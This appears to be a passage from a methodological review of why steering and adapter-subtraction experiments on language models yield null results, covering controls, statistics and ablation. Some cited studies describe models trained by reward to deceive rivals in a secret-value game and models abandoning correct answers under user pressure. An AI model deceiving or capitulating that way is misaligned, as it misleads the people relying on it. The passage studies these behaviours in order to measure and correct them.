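Suppose an adapter at its trained strength shifts style by 4 and the target behaviour by 1, and the text becomes incoherent if the style moves by more than 1 in either direction. The largest usable strength is then 0.25, which changes the behaviour by only 0.25. If flipping an answer takes a change of 0.5, no usable strength flips it. An adapter containing only the behavioural part could flip it at half strength.

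There is evidence of such shared content in language models. Lowet and Kurzeja's control adapters changed safety and tool use by themselves. Hu, Li and colleagues' adapter for false answers had also learned to follow instructions, which may be why subtracting the whole adapter did little to improve truthfulness. Qiu and colleagues note that image adapters also often change content related to their main subject, as well as the subject itself.

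Generic effects do not always dominate. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing* (2025) trained a LoRA adapter for Phi-3-small, a 7-billion-parameter model, to generate one text, then subtracted the adapter at strength 1. The paper used Rouge-L, a score for overlapping word sequences, to measure how closely the model's output matched three texts.

| Text | Before | After | Fall |
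|---|---|---|---|
| The training text | 0.257 | 0.114 | 56% |
| A closely related text | 0.269 | 0.156 | 42% |
| A less related text | 0.194 | 0.154 | 21% |

(The paper reports the second fall as 52 percent, which does not match its scores.) The fall for the less related text is a rough measure of the general damage, and the score for the training text fell well over twice as much. So most of the adapter's effect on the training text was specific to that text or similar ones.

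*MAAT* tries to separate the two kinds of content inside a single adapter by subtracting only the half of its r dimensions most closely linked to the unwanted material. A later phase trains the model to recover its other abilities, with a penalty if the B matrices move back towards what was subtracted. Selecting dimensions can't separate style from the target behaviour if one dimension carries both.

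A researcher can check for generic effects by subtracting a control adapter. If this shifts the activations in similar directions to subtracting the target adapter, and has the same effects on length, tone and fluency, those effects are generic. The researcher can then subtract the difference between the target and control adapters, at a strength that reduces fluency as much as subtracting the target adapter did. If the answers now change, the content shared by the two adapters was hiding the effect.

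### New singular directions

LoRA can also add directions that have no close counterpart in the original weight matrix. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training in LLaMA2 7B and RoBERTa-base, a smaller model for classifying text. They call a singular vector of the trained matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold. Among the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix, LoRA produced many intruder dimensions, at ranks up to at least 256 in LLaMA2, while full fine-tuning produced almost none.

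To find out what these directions do, the researchers weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix. In a LLaMA2 model trained on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30 percent of their strength lowered test accuracy by 0.1 percent but reduced forgetting, the loss of earlier language modelling ability, by a third. Weakening original directions of similar size made forgetting worse. The strongest new directions therefore seem to cause much of the forgetting while contributing little to the trained task.

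These experiments weaken directions but do not reverse them, so their implications for subtraction can only be inferred. If an adapter contributes the part σuvᵀ, subtraction contributes −σuvᵀ, which equals σ(−u)vᵀ. This part has the same strength and responds to the same input direction, but its output points the opposite way. Subtracting the adapter from the original model therefore introduces new directions rather than restoring a more original state. If the damage comes mainly from the size of the disturbance, it should appear whether the adapter is added or subtracted. If the strongest directions contribute little to the trained behaviour, a large ‖BAx‖ on the test inputs does not guarantee that subtraction will affect the answer.

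Subtraction can still work when an adapter adds intruder directions. The original singular vectors of a square matrix span the whole space, so an intruder is a mixture of them. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector can be spread so evenly that its cosine similarity with each of them is only 1/64, or about 0.016. The original matrix still responds to such a vector, and later layers may use what the adapter writes. To test whether they do, a researcher can split the adapter into its intruder directions and the remainder, subtract each part separately, and measure the answer margin and perplexity. If the intruders raise perplexity and only the remainder moves the margin, subtracting the remainder alone should allow a higher strength.

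## How can a true null be told from a failed experiment?

Explanations for a null result, such as an inactive adapter or a later layer that cancels the edit, are worth pursuing only if the experiment could have shown an effect. A vector attached to the wrong layer, a program that misreads answers or a test set of only 50 questions can also leave the measured behaviour unchanged. Researchers can rule out these causes with checks, starting with the easiest.

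### Does the edit reach the output?

The first check is to run the intervention code at strength 0. The logits should match those of the original model, because a vector multiplied by zero adds nothing. If they differ, the code is changing something else. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the zero-strength run used the same code and prompts as the steered runs, so it also served as their baseline.

For an adapter, strength 0 should give the original model and strength 1 the trained one. If strengths 1 and −1 give the same logits, the code may have flipped the sign of both matrices, A and B, instead of only one.

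Rounding can cause small differences even at steering strength 0. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), the cosine similarity between a prompt's activations at 16-bit and 32-bit precision fell as low as 0.976 at one layer. The paper used 32-bit precision for everything else. A perfect match can also be suspicious. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compared two runs of the same prompts with different batch sizes, which normally causes slight rounding differences, and found none. Its author could not explain this and does not treat the measurement as a valid estimate of rounding error.

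The next check compares the logits for the first generated token with and without the edit, at a strength above 0. Logits are a more sensitive test than generated text. If they are identical, the edit never took effect, as when Xun's detector did not switch on the correction in the worlds that needed it. If they differ, doubling a small strength should roughly double the difference.

### Can the experiment detect a known effect?

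A positive control applies the same procedure where an effect should occur. For steering, this could be a vector that already works in the same model, added at the same layer and tokens with similar strengths. For adapter subtraction, the researcher can add the adapter and check whether the trained behaviour appears. If it does, the adapter has learned the behaviour and the test can detect it, but subtracting the adapter might still not suppress it.

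The measuring instrument needs a positive control too. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards two kinds of empathy, "Recognition" (showing an understanding of the other person's experience) and "Resonance" (responding with feeling). Each steering vector was the average activation for 100 counselling replies with a lot of that kind of empathy minus the average for 100 replies with none. Both vectors separated such replies well on held-out data.

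Steering along the Recognition direction clearly changed the text. Jisun used a separate model to compare the meaning of steered and unsteered replies, and their cosine similarity was only 0.78 to 0.83. But a classifier that scores Recognition from 0 to 2 gave almost the same score at every steering strength. To test whether the classifier could detect a change, Jisun ran it on unsteered replies to 40 emotional and 40 neutral prompts. The table shows the difference between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations.

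| Classifier score | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance | 3.5 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Recognition | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

In Qwen, the Recognition score could not distinguish replies to someone in distress from replies to a factual question. Steering would probably cause subtler differences than that, so Jisun also built 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how specifically they showed understanding. The classifier did not reliably tell them apart (p = 0.16). It also gave none of 617 other replies the middle of its three levels. Jisun therefore describes the effect of adding the Recognition vector as unmeasurable rather than absent.

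Six volunteers compared pairs of replies written to differ in warmth, and only 23 of their 42 judgements matched the intended answer. This is close to chance, so their judgements of steered replies provide little evidence for telling a true null from a failed experiment.

The classifier could detect Resonance, and adding the Resonance vector raised the score by 0.29 in Qwen (26 percent of the difference between emotional and neutral prompts), 0.11 in Llama (8 percent) and 0.05 in Gemma (4 percent). The Llama gain appeared only at a layer where the direction was more closely tied to surface wording.

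### Signs, strengths and random directions

A single strength can easily miss an effect. In the game that *The Truth Was Never Gone* uses, the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The author steered Gemma 2 9B, with instructions to play this way, along a direction from which a probe can read the secret value. At strengths of up to about 9 percent of the typical activation length, the model told rivals the truth in 21 to 23 percent of trials, compared with 21 percent without steering. Larger strengths had more effect:

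| Strength, relative to typical activation length | −1.37 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful when the value is 1 | 36.5% | 41.9% | 52.4% | 43.1% |
| Truthful when the value is 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful overall | 18% | 21% | 26% | 22% |

A researcher who tried only the weak strengths and the strongest positive one would have found almost no effect. The negative strength lowered the rate of truthful answers, but it would have raised the rate if any disturbance of this size made the model more truthful.

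Another direction, taken from a probe trained only on conversations with allies, moved the rate for the value 1 between 16.1 and 92.9 percent at the same layer. This served as a positive control for the layer and the strengths, so neither can explain why the first direction had so little effect.

In a version of Qwen2.5 14B that had learned through rewards to deceive, the first direction produced no truthful answers at 1.09 times the typical activation length. At 2.18 times that length, 56.9 percent of answers were truthful when the value was 1. A null result at one strength therefore may not hold at a higher one, although an edit twice as long as the activation is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

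Comparing a steering vector with random vectors is fair only if they have the same length. Jisun first scaled each vector by how much activations vary along it, which made the random vectors shorter. They barely changed the text (cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.98), but the difference in length may explain part of the contrast with the empathy vectors. A later comparison used 12 random vectors of equal length at the same layer. In Qwen they raised the Resonance score by 0.016 on average, and none raised it as much as the Resonance vector did.

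The number of random vectors also limits the strength of the evidence. A steering vector no different from 12 random ones would still rank first of the 13 with a probability of 1/13, or 0.077. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 this way requires at least 19 random vectors. For adapters, the equivalent control is a random weight change that matches the adapter's in size at every layer. Ilharco and colleagues used this control for task vectors.

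### Does the behaviour have room to move?

A rate that is already 0 cannot fall. The reward-trained Gemma model in *The Truth Was Never Gone* deceived the rival in every trial before any steering, so the experiment could detect only an increase in truthful answers. At the weaker strengths there were none in 1,000 trials. If the true rate were p, the probability of seeing none would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

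which falls to 5 percent at p = 0.003. This is where the upper limit of 0.3 percentage points comes from. It applies to one condition at a time, and the author looked at eight. Dividing the 5 percent by eight gives a limit of about 0.5 points that covers them all.

Raising the strength to 1.35 times the typical activation length still produced no truthful answers, except at the strongest negative setting, which produced 2 in 1,000. Increasing the strength therefore did not remove the null. But these results can't show whether steering made the model even more inclined to deceive. Answer margins, or prompts on which the model sometimes told the truth, could have shown this.

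The study includes such prompts, in which the model must work out the secret value by comparing two numbers. Without steering, Qwen2.5 14B told rivals the truth in 60.9 percent of trials when the value was 1 and 14.5 percent when it was 0, so both rates could rise or fall. As the steering strength along the ally-trained probe's direction went from negative to positive, the rate rose from 52.6 to 68.9 percent for the value 1 and fell from 18.6 to 11.4 percent for the value 0. A push towards answering "1" would produce this pattern whether or not the model uses the direction to represent the truth.

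A test can also leave little room for improvement because the available options hardly differ. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* describes an attempt to use a probe to choose which of several branches of a computation to continue. The branches so rarely led to different outcomes that even a perfect choice could hardly have helped, and the author considers the test inconclusive.

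### Comparing answers to the same questions

When a model answers the same questions with and without an edit, the researcher should compare the two answers to each question. McNemar's test does this using only the answers that changed between right and wrong. If b answers went from wrong to right and c from right to wrong, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

An edit with no net effect would correct about as many answers as it damaged. In Liu's medical experiment, ablation corrected 131 of 1,273 answers and damaged 177, a net loss of 46 answers, or 3.6 percentage points. The test statistic is the square of that difference divided by the total number of changes, 46² / 308 = 6.87, which gives a p-value of 0.009. A common correction for small counts subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 6.57 and the p-value of 0.010 that Liu reports.

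The same net change can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many answers changed in total. The second row is hypothetical, and the third uses counts derived from Liu's published rates for the matched steering vector.

| Corrected | Damaged | Net change | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131 | 177 | −46 | 6.87 | 0.009 |
| 477 | 523 | −46 | 2.12 | 0.15 |
| 142 | 144 | −2 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

Treating the two sets of answers as if they came from different questions wastes information. With an accuracy of about 66 percent, an ordinary comparison of two percentages would give the ablation result a p-value of about 0.06, so the loss could be mistaken for a null effect.

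The test assumes the pairs are independent, but several sampled answers to the same question are not independent, because a hard question tends to produce several wrong answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* accounts for this by resampling whole questions when computing confidence intervals.

### How large an effect could the test have missed?

A high p-value means only that the data are compatible with no effect. The confidence interval shows what else they are compatible with. For n paired answers, the standard error of the change in accuracy is approximately

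√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With 142 corrections and 144 damages, the standard error of the net change is 1.33 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimated change of −0.2 points, from −2.8 to +2.4. The data are therefore compatible with a loss or a gain of 2 points.

Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. With the same standard error and the usual threshold of p < 0.05, it would be:

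| True change in accuracy | Probability of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 12% |
| 1.5 points | 20% |
| 2.5 points | 47% |
| 3.7 points | 80% |
| 5 points | 96% |

An experiment of this size would usually miss a gain of 1 or 2 points. To detect a 1-point gain 80 percent of the time, it would need about 17,600 questions if answers changed at the same rate.

To claim that an effect is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, called the margin, then uses two one-sided tests to rule out a loss or a gain at least that large. Both tests must succeed. Liu chose a margin of 2.5 points. The estimate of −0.16 lies 1.76 standard errors above −2.5 and 2.00 below +2.5, which gives p-values of 0.039 and 0.023. The result passes because the larger p-value is below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

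With a margin of 2 points, the same data would have failed the test, with a p-value of 0.08. The data therefore show only that the vector changed accuracy by less than 2.5 points, which does not rule out a gain of 1 point. Passing also took some luck, because an experiment of this size would pass only about 19 percent of the time even if the true effect were exactly zero.

Some results show neither an effect nor equivalence. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compared models trained through rewards to deceive with models instructed to deceive, in eight matched pairs. On one measure of how their probe directions were oriented, the average difference was 0.021, with a 90 percent interval from −0.009 to 0.051. The interval included zero, so the result did not show a difference, but it extended just beyond the margin of 0.05, so the equivalence test failed (p = 0.056). *Operational Proto-Introspection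 in Looped Language Models* calls a result "unresolved" when its interval is too wide to show an effect or rule one out.

On another measure, all eight pairs tied exactly, with an AUROC of 0.000 in both models. Because this is the lowest possible value, the ties are not evidence that the models are equivalent. The test is undefined because the scores don't vary.

### A null about decoding

Aamir and Bin Adil applied several of these checks before attempting any intervention. They wanted to know whether a model's activations can be used to predict capitulation, their term for giving up a correct answer under pressure. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B general knowledge questions. After the model answered, the user objected in one of four ways, and the model answered again. The table covers the questions each model first answered correctly, 159 for Qwen and 164 for Llama.

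| The user's objection | Qwen switched to a wrong answer | Llama switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the model is sure | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Says that everyone else disagrees | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| Claims to be an expert | 37.7% | 37.2% |
| Says that the answer is upsetting | 37.7% | 52.4% |
| All objections | 41.8% | 43.1% |

Paired comparisons confirmed that the models responded differently to the same pressure. Qwen changed its answer to 32 questions only after simple doubt and to 13 only after the emotional objection. For Llama, the counts were 8 and 32. Both differences remained statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons (p = 0.040 and p = 0.001). When the first answer was wrong, the same objections led to the correct one in only 12.5 and 14.0 percent of cases.

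These figures depend on how a program grades the answers. Suppose the correct answer is Mars and the model says, "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus." A program that searches for the correct answer finds "Mars" and counts this as the model keeping its answer. Compared with grading by a language model, string matching undercounted capitulation by about 18 percentage points in Qwen and 24 in Llama. This kind of error can hide the effect of an intervention. If a program misses two fifths of all capitulations, a real fall of 10 points in the capitulation rate will look like a fall of 6.

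The code that read the language model's grades also had a bug at first. It searched for "CORRECT", which occurs inside "INCORRECT", so it counted every wrong answer as right. Aamir and Bin Adil noticed because the pilot recorded no wrong answers, which is impossible for such a small model.

They then looked for a capitulation direction at the last token before the second answer, in every layer. For each question on which the model switched under some objections and held firm under others, they subtracted the average activation for holding firm from the average for switching, then averaged these differences over questions. Comparing cases of the same question keeps the direction from simply representing topics on which the model tends to give in.

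In a pilot with 52 cases from 13 questions, the researchers tested the direction on the same cases they had used to build it. It seemed to work, separating switching from holding firm with an AUROC of 0.81 and doing almost as well in every layer. But each case pulls its own group's average towards itself, and with 1,536 numbers per activation and only 52 cases, this pull is enough to separate almost any two groups. With one example per group, the mean difference always separates them perfectly, whatever the labels.

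When the researchers tested each question with a direction built from the others, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They held out whole questions because the cases for one question share most of their text. As the sample grew to 355 cases, the score on the direction's own training data also fell, from 0.79 to 0.62 at the selected layer.

The full test required an AUROC of at least 0.70 on held-out questions, a criterion fixed in advance. The AUROC also had to exceed a threshold based on 20 repetitions with shuffled labels. The positive control used the same procedure to find a direction for whether the prompt contained an objection at all.

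| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with both outcomes | 48 | 40 |
| Capitulation, best layer, held-out questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control, held-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Llama's score is indistinguishable from chance. Qwen's is slightly above the threshold, but it is also the best of 28 layers. The shuffled scores averaged 0.504, which suggests that they come from a single layer rather than the best of 28, so Qwen's small excess may be luck. The positive control shows that the procedure works on an easy test. The control's direction appeared in the first layers and probably reflects the length and format of the prompt, so the result doesn't show that the procedure would find a subtle direction.

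Aamir and Bin Adil planned to ablate the direction only if it met their criterion. It did not, so they ran no intervention. Their null result shows a limit on what a linear probe of this kind can decode from two very small models just before they answer, but it does not test steering. It also does not contradict Genadi and colleagues' accurate probes for sycophancy, which were used on dialogues that already contained the second answer.

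The researchers suggest that a weak signal could also explain why steering has failed in other studies, but this remains untested. Nadaf's function vectors steered well in cases where the logit lens could not decode the answer, so poor decoding does not guarantee that steering will fail.

### What adding and ablating can each show

Adding a vector tests whether a direction is sufficient to change the answer, and ablating it tests whether the direction is necessary. The two tests can disagree even when both work properly. Suppose a model answers A by default, and its answer depends on two numbers in an activation. A researcher can add 2 to the first number when both are 0, or set the first number to 0 when both are 2.

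| The model answers B if | After adding 2 to the first number of (0, 0) | After ablating the first number of (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| either number is above 1 | changes from A to B | stays at B |
| both numbers are above 1 | stays at A | changes from B to A |

In the first row, the first number is sufficient but not necessary, because the second number can substitute for it. In the second row, the first number is necessary but not sufficient. The model uses the first number in both cases, yet each row contains a null effect, so neither null alone would show that the model ignores that number.

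Assuming that the earlier checks have succeeded and the confidence interval is narrow, each kind of null permits a limited conclusion:

| Null result | What it permits one to conclude | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe fails on held-out questions | The probe found no strong linear signal at that layer and token | The information is elsewhere or in a nonlinear form |
| Adding a vector does not change the behaviour | That push is not sufficient at the tested strengths, layers and tokens | The direction works together with others, or needs a different edit |
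| Ablating a direction does not change the behaviour | The behaviour does not need that component | Another direction carries the same information |
| Subtracting an adapter does not change the behaviour | Reversing that weight change does not suppress the behaviour at the tested strengths | The behaviour has another route, or another adapter would work |

None of these conclusions covers an answer that changed for the wrong reason, so relabelling the options is still useful when the target score changes.

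Jisun may have found a direction that is necessary but not sufficient for Recognition in Gemma. Ablating it lowered the classifier's Recognition score from 0.31 to 0.11, clearly more than random ablations did. The classifier cannot detect subtle changes in Recognition, but this change was about as large as the difference between emotional and neutral prompts, which it can detect in Gemma. Ablation also shortened the replies from about 100 words to 66. Adjusted for length, the classifier's score still fell by 0.19, but the fall in GPT-4o's ratings shrank from 0.40 to 0.13 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The experiment can't show that the direction is insufficient, because the effect of adding it could not be measured.

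In Llama and Qwen, ablation had no detectable effect on the ratings. Jisun used only 15 prompts for each model, so the test could detect only changes of about 1 point or more on a seven-point scale. These results rule out a large effect, but not one as small as Gemma's.

A null result from ablation also needs evidence that the edit removed its target. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, ablating the direction for the secret value left the model's truthful answers to allies unchanged, but a new probe trained on the ablated activations could still decode the value perfectly. When the author removed up to eight directions, the new probe's AUROC never fell below 0.91 at layer 24. At layer 32 it fell to about 0.60, still slightly above the 0.58 that shuffled labels could produce.

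The model could therefore have kept using the secret value after every ablation. The unchanged answers show that it did not need the removed directions, but not whether it needed the information. To test that, a researcher would have to keep removing directions until a new probe does no better than with shuffled labels, and then check the answers again.
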